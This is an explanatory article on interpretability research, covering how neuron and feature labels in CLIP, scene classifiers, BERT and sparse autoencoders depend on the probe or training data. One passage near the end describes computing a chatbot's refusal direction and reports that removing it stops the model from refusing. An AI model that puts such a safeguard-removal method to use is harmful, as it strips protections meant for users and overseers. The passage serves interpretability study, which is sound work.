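# Reading a vision model from its activations or from its weights: dataset dependence, head-level labels and data-free methods

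## What activations and weights are, and how CLIP's image encoder works

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. For networks that process images, the result is usually a short label for one part, such as "detects dogs" for a neuron. Most researchers arrive at the label by running pictures through the network and looking for what the pictures that trigger the part's strongest responses have in common. It is therefore unclear how much of a label like "detects red" comes from the network and how much comes from the choice of pictures.

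### Activations, weights and probe datasets

A network's weights are the parameters it learned in training, and they stay the same for every image it processes afterwards. An activation is a number or vector that some part of the network produces when it processes a particular image. Suppose a unit receives the average colour of a picture and computes red minus half of green minus half of blue. Its weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A picture of a fire engine with colour values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gives an activation of 0.8, and a lawn with values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives −0.2. Anyone can see from the weights that the unit measures redness, but someone who has only the activations, and whose pictures contain no red things except fire engines, could just as well conclude that it detects fire engines.

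Weights are harder to read in a real network than in the toy example. A unit deep inside a real network takes in the outputs of many other units, and its weights are a long list of numbers with no colour names attached. Reading them requires some way to translate the numbers into words.

Researchers call the pictures they use for such tests a probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that it is typically not the network's training data, and that researchers have mostly chosen it based on which collections have concept labels. In one of their cases, neuron 239 of a scene classifier was labelled "pool-table" with one collection and "horse" with another, although the weights were identical. Dataset dependence means that the label changes when the probe dataset changes.

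Dataset bias is a different fault from dataset dependence. A label suffers from dataset bias when the probe dataset over-represents or under-represents something and this skews the label. Dogs had a base rate of 12.0% in one of the two collections that Ramaswamy and colleagues used and 0.5% in the other, and they suspect that such differences explain why the labels diverged. But a biased label can also stay the same across probe datasets. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a pneumonia model with a neuron that is labelled "lung opacity" but really responds to hospital-specific markings on the X-rays. If every probe X-ray with an opaque lung also had the markings, the activations could not separate the two, and a second probe dataset from the same hospitals would produce the same wrong label. Labels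 can also depend on the dataset without being biased, since a fair sample of kitchens and a fair sample of streets may well give one neuron two different labels.

Yan and colleagues define a neuron as a function *f* from images to activation values, and a concept as a function *c* from images to the probability that the concept is present. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest similarity sim(*f*, *c*), which could be, for instance, the probability that the two functions agree on an image. Nobody can compute this similarity over all possible images, so researchers estimate it on the *n* images of the probe dataset. For this agreement measure and a single concept, the estimate lies within √(log(2/δ) / (2*n*)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the bound to hold for all candidate concepts at once, δ has to be divided by the number of candidates. With 10,000 images,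 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the margin is only about 0.023.

Another common measure is how reliably the neuron ranks images with the concept above images without it. Its margin also grows as the concept's frequency ρ falls, in proportion to 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)). At the two dog rates, the margin for "dog" is about 4.6 times as wide in the collection with few dogs, for the same number of images.

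All this mathematics concerns sampling error and assumes that the probe images are independent random draws from one underlying distribution. The "true" similarity is an average over that distribution, so a neuron has a correct label only once the distribution is specified. A larger probe dataset of the same kind of picture makes the label steadier, but it doesn't prevent the label from changing when someone switches to another kind of picture.

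### CLIP and its shared space

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of models from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of an image and a text, which they collected from the internet. It has two halves. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector, and both vectors have the same length, so that one can compare them directly. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

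cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training works on batches of *N* pairs, raising the cosine similarity of the *N* real pairs and lowering that of the *N*² − *N* wrong combinations. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held just over a billion combinations. Over many batches, pictures and the words that describe them end up near each other in a shared space.

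The shared space lets CLIP do zero-shot classification, which means sorting images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to classify. To tell cats from dogs, one can run the sentences "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog." through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder, then pick the sentence whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

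The shared space is also useful for interpretability. In an ordinary image classifier, a direction in a middle layer is just a list of numbers until someone runs images through the network and sees which ones produce it. In CLIP, a direction in the shared space can be compared directly with the embeddings of words. Radford and colleagues mapped each encoder's output into this space with a linear projection, because a non-linear one made no noticeable difference to training efficiency. A linear projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so if the image encoder's output is a sum of contributions from its parts, we can project each contribution separately and find the words closest to it.

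*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a method called TextSpan to label CLIP's attention heads from their outputs on images. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SITH to label directions inside a head from that head's weights.

The dictionary is imperfect, partly because some words are ambiguous. ImageNet contains both the bird and the machine called "crane", and the text encoder can't distinguish them from the word alone. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* also explains that image vectors and text vectors tend to cluster in separate cone-shaped regions of the shared space. A direction from the image side may therefore not line up with the text for the right concept unless one first corrects for the offset.

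### The vision transformer as a sum

CLIP's image encoder comes in several designs. Both methods work on the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. It first cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, 1,024 numbers long in the "Large" version, and the network adds a position embedding that marks where the patch was in the image. The network also places an extra vector, the class token (CLS), before the patch vectors. Its starting value is the same for every image. By the last layer it has gathered information from the patches, and its final state, projected into the shared space, is CLIP's representation of the image.

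Between start and finish stand 24 layers in the Large version. Each consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (many papers write MLP). Attention moves information between positions; the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Neither replaces what it receives. Each computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, which means that the class token's final state is a plain sum:

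final state = starting value + outputs of the 24 attention blocks + outputs of the 24 feed-forward blocks

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. The paper develops this account for small language models with only attention blocks, but the algebra also holds for CLIP.

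One complication is layer normalisation, which re-centres and rescales the vectors before each block and before the final projection. Its learned parameters can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. The rescaling factor, which depends on the image, changes the length of each term in the sum but not its direction.

### What an attention head computes

Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 16 in the Large version, and the block's output is the sum of theirs. One head computes

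A X W_VO

Here X is the table of current vectors, one row for the class token and one for each patch. A is the attention pattern, a square table of numbers between 0 and 1. Each row of A gives the share that every position contributes to one receiving position, and the shares in a row add up to 1. W_VO is the value-output matrix, the product of the head's value weights and its output weights.

The head computes A afresh for each image, through the formula

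A = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √*d*)

where W_Q and W_K are two further weight matrices (the query and key weights), *d* is the head's internal width, and softmax turns each row of scores into shares. X appears twice in it. A different picture therefore gives a different A. W_VO is the same for all pictures.

Elhage and colleagues stress that this splits the head's work into two separable operations: A determines where information comes from, and W_VO determines what the head reads there and how it writes it. In an example from Gentile and colleagues, the attention pattern routes information from an apple patch to the class token, and W_VO determines what that information is, such as redness.

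For example, suppose each vector has only two entries, redness and roundness. The apple patch is (2, 1), a patch of sky is (0, 0), and W_VO keeps redness and drops roundness. If the class token puts 0.9 of its attention on the apple and 0.1 on the sky, the head writes 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 0) = (1.8, 0). If the two attention weights are swapped, it writes (0.2, 0), which is nine times smaller but points in the same direction. Because W_VO drops roundness, the head can't write roundness for any image or attention pattern.

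In the real network, W_VO is a 1,024 by 1,024 table, but it is the product of two factors with a shared inner dimension of only 64, so the head can write along at most 64 independent directions. An analyst can find those directions without running any images. But how often and how strongly the head uses them depends on A and X.

### Direct effects and ablation

A component's direct effect is what it adds directly to the final representation, excluding its indirect effect through later layers. For example, if a head in layer 5 marks the edges of objects and a head in layer 22 uses those marks to recognise triangles, the layer 5 head may add almost nothing useful directly to the final representation and still be indispensable.

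To find out how much a component matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with something uninformative, and measure how far performance drops. Zero-ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean-ablation uses the component's average output over some dataset. If a component's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1 and averages 5.0, mean-ablation removes only the small variation that could distinguish one image from another. Zero-ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers may rely on.

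*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that many regard zeroing as more aggressive than mean-ablation because it can give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive. But mean-ablation needs a dataset to average over, so a test of importance that uses it can depend on the data, just as a label can. The experiments in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 samples for this average.

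Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to choose which layers of CLIP to analyze. They worked with OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP, and computed the means over ImageNet's validation images. When they replaced the direct effects of all feed-forward blocks at once, the Large model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. A smaller model lost 3.2 percentage points and a larger one 1.7. Replacing the direct effects of the early attention blocks also changed accuracy little, and it collapsed only when they reached the last four. They therefore analyzed only those four layers, which hold 64 heads in the Large model, and Gentile and colleagues did the same.

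This is good evidence about which components contribute directly to the final representation, but not that the rest of the network does nothing. The ablation changed only direct effects, so the late heads still received everything the feed-forward blocks and early layers had computed.

### Units with several meanings

Some units don't fit a single label, whichever pictures are used, because they respond to several unrelated concepts. These units are called polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, and another that responds to people in some images and to a bracket in others. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that standard explanation tools handle such units badly because the tools were not designed to show several concepts at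 once.

Polysemantic units make dataset dependence worse. If the dataset contains only pictures of a vegetable market, the donut-and-carrot neuron looks like a carrot detector. A probe dataset with plenty of both foods would reveal both responses, but a method that allows only one label per neuron would still have to drop one of them or use a vague label like "food". This second problem is coarseness, meaning that the explanation covers too large a piece of the network, and it needs a different fix.

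Dividing the network into smaller pieces partly reduces coarseness. In a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) pairs single neurons with single attention heads, but some pairs still respond to several things. *DUNE* (2026) splits a polysemantic unit into subunits that each have fewer meanings and whose activations add up exactly to the original. It finds the split by running a probe dataset of images through the network, so the subunits still depend on those images.

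## One scene classifier explained with two image collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much an explanation of a network changes when only the probe dataset changes. Their network was a ResNet18, a small convolutional network trained on the Places365 photographs to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. They applied three explanation methods to it, each once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal. Both collections include labels for the objects and object parts in each picture.

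### How the three methods use labelled images

The simplest method never looks inside the network. It turns each picture into a list of ones and zeros that record which concepts are present, and a logistic regression learns to predict the network's chosen scene from that list alone. In one example, the score for "bedroom" begins

score = 4.2 × bed − 1.5 × coffee table + 1.3 × sky − 1.3 × sofa …

and runs to 37 concepts. To keep such lists short, the fit minimises its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. A large weight shows that a concept and a prediction tend to occur together, but not that the network uses the concept.

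NetDissect, which labels single neurons, comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. A neuron in a convolutional network produces a map of activations, one for each position in the picture. NetDissect runs the whole probe dataset through the network and sets a threshold for each neuron that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all positions in all pictures. It enlarges each map to the size of the picture, marks the area above the threshold, and compares this area *M* with the area *L* that the collection's labels assign to a concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with both sums running over the dataset:

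IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, horses cover 2,000 and the two areas share 300, the IoU is 300/2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. They concede that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set", because a neuron can't receive a label for a concept that nobody has annotated. The activation level above which a neuron marks a pixel also depends on the dataset, because it is set so that every neuron marks about 0.5% of the positions in any collection, even one that contains nothing the neuron normally responds to.

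Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It looks for a direction in a whole layer. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. TCAV then asks whether a small step along *v* would raise the network's score *h* for a class such as "zebra". For a picture with activations *f*(*x*), the answer is the sign of

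*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive *S*, and a score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with new random pictures and tested whether the scores differed significantly from 0.5.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concept vectors from the two collections, but not the final TCAV scores. Their results therefore show that the vectors' directions differ, but not how much the scores would have differed.

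### What changed with the collection

The table shows the logistic regression's most heavily weighted concepts for five of the ten randomly chosen scenes that they report.

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
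| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The two lists share exactly one concept in eight of the ten scenes and none in the other two, counting "shelf" and "shelves" as different. Differences in vocabulary may explain part of this, because a regression can't include "ice rink" if the collection lacks that label, but they don't easily explain why "dog" is listed for a corn field.

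NetDissect found 123 neurons in the second-to-last layer that passed the 0.04 cut-off with both collections. The main text gives 60 as the number with very different labels, but the supplement gives 69 (56%) and lists all 69. For example, neuron 257 is labelled a tent detector with ADE20k and a bus detector with Pascal, while neuron 384 changes from "washer" to "bicycle". The exact count depends on judgement, because the list includes changes between related labels, such as from "car" to "bus" and from "sea" to "boat", but excludes pairs such as "plant" and "potted plant".

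For the concept vectors, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts with a base rate of over 1% in the two collections combined. Each vector detected its concept well in its own collection. On average, a vector ranked a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it 92.0% of the time in ADE20k and 88.1% of the time in Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.087, which corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The paper's figure gives this mean, but its text gives 0.078. The 32 values in the supplement have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078. The layer has 512 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95% of the time. Even the most similar pair, for "ceiling", reached only 0.267.

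### Base rates and backgrounds

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test their suspicion that unequal base rates cause the differences. They could, for example, have removed dog pictures from Pascal until the rate fell from 12.0% to ADE20k's 0.5%. For NetDissect, though, arithmetic is enough to show how a base rate can change a label.

Suppose that a dog fills 5% of any picture it appears in. Dogs then cover 0.6% of all the pixels in Pascal and 0.025% of those in ADE20k. A perfect dog detector still marks about 0.5% of the positions in either collection, so its IoU could reach 0.83 on Pascal but only 0.05 on ADE20k, where 95% of the positions it marked would not be dogs. Any concept that overlapped those other positions enough to have a slightly higher IoU would become the detector's label instead.

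Base rates can't be the whole explanation, because the two vectors for "chair" have a cosine of only 0.034 even though chairs are about equally common in the two collections (16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal). Another explanation in the supplement is that the pictures themselves differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A classifier trained on Pascal could recognise beds partly by the animals lying on them, which would be useless on ADE20k.

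Classifiers do take this kind of shortcut. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary concept classifiers for 148 objects on a larger network, ResNet50. For each object, they then trained a new classifier to detect pictures that the ordinary one had wrongly flagged as containing it. The new "car" classifier, for instance, was trained without any pictures of cars. The new classifiers still averaged 74% accuracy when tested on pictures with and without the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine of 0.62, so the ordinary classifiers had apparently learned much the same background clues, such as roads and vegetation for "car".

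This explains how two vectors can both detect a concept well and still be nearly unrelated. High accuracy only requires a direction that separates the pictures being used, and different backgrounds allow different directions. A concept can also be easy to read from a layer that never uses it for a prediction, a point *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes about importance scores.

Some of the difference could also be chance. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how much a concept vector changes when an analyst keeps the concept pictures but draws new random pictures for comparison. They warn that one run may give a TCAV score of 0.7 and the next 0.5. The variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures. The variance of the final TCAV score may not fall at this rate, because the score counts only the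 sign of each picture's sensitivity and some pictures have a sensitivity of zero.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report comparing vectors from two halves of the same collection, which would have shown how much of the 85-degree angle was due to chance. But a larger sample would not make the vectors from the two collections agree. In Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis, the vector converges as *N* grows to a limit that depends on the concept images and on the distribution from which the random images are drawn.

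### Could the neurons simply have several meanings?

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons were not the reason labels differed between ADE20k and Pascal. They scored each of the 69 neurons whose labels changed on both of its labels in both collections, and only seven passed the cut-off for both concepts within one collection. Neuron 239, labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, scored 0.069 for "pool table" and 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k; on Pascal it scored 0.171 for "horse" and 0.0 for "pool table".

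This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Eighteen of the 69 neurons have the Pascal label "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 score 0.0 for that label on ADE20k. But the ADE20k labels are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the scores are probably zero because the label names don't match. Low base rates cause a similar problem, because a neuron could respond strongly to horses and still fail the cut-off in a collection with very few horses.

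Neuron 239 passed the cut-off for pool tables in one collection and for horses in the other, so it may well respond to both. If it does, its labels are too coarse as well as dependent on the dataset.

### Matching the probe dataset to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues propose choosing a probe dataset whose distribution is close to that of the training data. To measure how close it is, they replaced the network's last layer with a new one, trained only on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The original layer would reproduce them perfectly, so any shortfall reflects information that was in the training data but missing from the probe images. The new layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. In a separate check on a bird classifier, with probe images from the same bird collection as its training data, the figure was 89.3%.

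Judging by these numbers, ADE20k seems the better choice for this network, though having nearly twice as many images probably helped. A label can be wrong even when the figure is high, because a probe dataset that perfectly matched the training data would repeat any misleading association in it, like the hospital markings on the X-rays.

A matched dataset is often hard to get, because few large collections have concept labels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a method that doesn't need these labels. It uses CLIP to compare every probe image with every word on a list, then gives a neuron the word whose similarities to the images best fit the neuron's activations on them. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, notes that it can use any set of images. An analyst who has the training images can therefore use those.

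But the labels from this method seem to be less stable. Yan and colleagues resampled one probe dataset 100 times, picking images at random with replacement, and relabelled the neurons of a ResNet50 with each new dataset. For each neuron, their procedure returns the smallest set of most frequent labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. NetDissect's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which were more varied and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

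Resampling Pascal can show whether a label depends on a few images that happen to be in the collection, but not whether it depends on the collection itself, because every resample contains only Pascal pictures. Neuron 239 could be labeled "horse" in all 100 runs even if another collection would give it a different label.

Another safeguard is to test a label on pictures from another source. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed a label only if at least 80% of the pictures that Google Images returned for it activated the neuron. With the SUN2012 collection, 32 of 64 neurons passed, compared with 19 in an earlier experiment with ADE20k. The two experiments used different networks as well as different images, so they don't replicate the comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues. The test is lenient. One neuron passed as a detector of snowy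 mountains because 95% of the snowy-mountain pictures activated it, although 53% of the other pictures did too.

Matching the training data may be impossible for the largest models. OpenAI, for example, has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can only guess which images would match it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review by Anwar and others, describes the problem for language models, citing the results of Ramaswamy and colleagues alongside an experiment in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the choice of text. It treats both as examples of the same fault.

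The review finds it impractical to use the original training data as the probe dataset. Even finding the documents that most activate each neuron would take computing time proportional to that of the original training run. Using a sample would take less time, but the sample could omit concepts that the model uses. The review therefore recommends methods that start from a small dataset and keep adding examples likely to contain new concepts, for as long as the computing budget allows.

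## Language-model features whose meaning changes with the text

Labels in language models also depend on the probe dataset, as the scene classifier's labels did with ADE20k and Pascal. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of text through the same unchanged model. They found that a neuron could seem to have a clear meaning in one collection and an unrelated one in another, which they call an interpretability illusion.

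BERT is a Google language model that turns text into vectors. It splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds an extra token at the front, which plays much the same role as CLIP's class token. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this extra token's final vector, which has 768 numbers, to represent the whole sentence. They call each number a neuron, so their neurons are coordinates of the network's final vector, not units inside a layer.

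### Neuron 221

The sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly differ between datasets. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top ones asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top ones described dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. An analyst who read only the top Quora questions would have had good reason to label the neuron "meanings of songs".

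For the full experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 sentences from a random sample of Wikipedia, for a total of 624,712. They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern, which could be a shared topic or a shared form, such as similar length. Some sets held the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others held the ten whose vectors had the largest dot products with a random direction, which is a vector of random numbers. The rest held random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the sentences had been chosen.

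| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25. The 25 therefore seem to be sets of sentences, each from one corpus, and the average of 2.5 probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. Patterns were rarer in the novels, where both annotators found one in only 5 of the 12 sets chosen using a neuron or a random direction.

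### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

One cause is that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. Suppose that each vector had only two entries and the neuron was the first. Questions about songs might lie near (0.9, 0.8) and dated events near (0.9, −0.8). Both would activate the neuron equally, at 0.9, although they are far apart. If the second entry were always positive for Quora sentences and negative for Wikipedia sentences, the neuron's top sentences and its label would differ between the two corpora.

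The real activations only partly fit this picture. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between every pair of corpora, and the two ranges of activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. The corpus with the weaker activations may have lacked the kind of sentence the neuron responds to most.

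Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the existence of any pattern to BERT placing similar sentences near each other. If the top sentences for a direction come from the same neighbourhood, they will resemble each other whatever the direction means. To test this, they measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and to their nearest neighbours in the whole space, then calculated how much the two distributions of similarity overlapped. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise primarily from neighbourhoods. However, both overlaps are low on a measure that equals 1 when two distributions coincide, so the test supports neighbourhoods as a contributing cause better than as the main one.

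A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the farthest 1%, and even the farthest 10%.

The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40 sets.

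### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's space can represent a concept such as mathematics. The concept is global if a single direction leads to more and more mathematical sentences from any starting point. It is dataset-level if a direction does this only within the region that one corpus occupies. It is local if mathematical sentences form a cluster, so that the neighbours of "*e* = *mc*²" contain numbers and symbols, but no direction leads steadily towards more mathematical sentences.

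To look for concepts with a direction, they used single tokens as stand-ins. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, cut it into five equal groups and counted how often a token occurred in each. They then checked whether the counts rose or fell steadily across the groups. Five different counts can come in 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall steadily, so the chance rate is 1.7%.

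They tested 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. Between 22.7% and 29.6% of neuron-token pairs passed in each corpus, but only 1.9% passed in all four. If the counts were random and independent across corpora, 1.7% of pairs would pass in any one corpus and fewer than one in ten million would pass in all four. BERT therefore seems to have global directions, although most pairs that pass in one corpus fail in at least one other.

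The tokens linked to the most neurons across the corpora were common words rather than words about a particular topic. The frequency of "can" changed steadily with the activation of 120 of the 768 neurons, and that of "is" with 99. A label like "meanings of songs" that disappears in another corpus must describe a dataset-level or local concept rather than a global one, unless the annotators imagined it.

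### Random directions look as meaningful as neurons

The result for random directions is a more serious problem for the method than neuron 221's change of meaning. An analyst who learns that a neuron's label depends on the corpus can test more corpora, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, and may conclude that the neuron is polysemantic and needs several labels. But annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, which have no special role in the network. Even within a single corpus, then, a clear pattern among a direction's top sentences is no evidence that the network uses that direction to represent anything.

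The sets of random sentences show how often ten sentences share a pattern because the corpus has few topics, and that rate is reassuringly low at 14%. Only the random directions can show how often the geometry of the space alone produces a pattern, because the random sentences aren't the ten highest-scoring sentences along any direction.

The patterns may still reflect something real about BERT. A random direction can partly align with several directions that represent concepts, and its top sentences may show one of those concepts. The label would then be true of a region of the space but misleading as a description of the direction itself.

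The result may also be less serious for other kinds of neuron. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied feed-forward neurons in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia. They chose neurons whose output weights closely matched the vector of one particular token. Such neurons help to predict that token, and Neo and colleagues expect them to do so in any context. They also took their prompts from the Pile, a mixture of smaller datasets that includes code, books and academic writing. For each of 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head, the top prompts came from at least two of these datasets, and for 46 pairs they came from three or more. Neo and colleagues concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

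### How training data shape a sparse autoencoder

If neurons are often polysemantic, an alternative is to look for better directions. Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on a model's activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the standard form. The SAE turns an activation vector *h* into a list of feature activations *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the list:

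*z* = σ(W_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = W_dec *z* + *b*_dec

The function σ sets many entries of *z* to zero and leaves none of them negative. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (a penalty on active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and α sets the penalty's weight. A common variant, the TopK SAE, needs no penalty because it keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*. Each feature has one column of W_dec, a direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together form the SAE's dictionary. If only two features are active, with activations 3 and 1.5, the reconstructed vector is 3 times the first direction plus 1.5 times the second, plus the constant *b*_dec.

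For a neuron, only the label depends on the data, but for an SAE the directions being labelled do too, because training averages the error over activations from a particular collection of text. Suppose one possible feature would reduce the error by 1 on one activation in 100,000, and another would reduce it by 0.01 on one activation in 100. The second would reduce the average error ten times as much, so a dictionary with room for only one of them will probably contain the second.

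Making a sparse autoencoder (SAE) larger doesn't always help it capture rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes concepts that vary along a curve, such as a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error on such a concept by covering the curve with more and more directions, which may leave fewer for rarer features.

The text can also make two features hard to tell apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, minimising the reconstruction error can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. The hospital markings that accompanied every opaque lung made it hard to label a neuron for the same reason.

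### Two dictionaries for one chat model

An experiment from 2024 shows how much the training text can matter. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Feature Drift* as evidence that the choice of data influences which features an SAE finds. In the experiment, researchers trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot from Alibaba, using the Pile for one and a million chatbot conversations for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were the same.

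They then tested how well each dictionary could rebuild the model's refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Earlier work had shown that removing such a direction from a chatbot's activations stops it from refusing, and that adding the direction makes it refuse even harmless requests.

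A single feature from the chat dictionary matched the refusal direction so well that it took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to do better. The most relevant chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest web feature was coarser and was often active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are rare in web text while general mentions of harm are common.

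The text mattered even more than the version of the model. They also trained SAEs on activations from the base model, before it was tuned for chat. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

The comparison covers only one direction in one small model. It uses a single SAE for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference could come from the SAEs' random starting weights.

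### Features that fail on another kind of question

Even with a fixed dictionary, an analyst needs a dataset to find the feature for a particular concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. They used ready-made dictionaries with about 131,000 features for two layers of Gemma 2, Google's language model.

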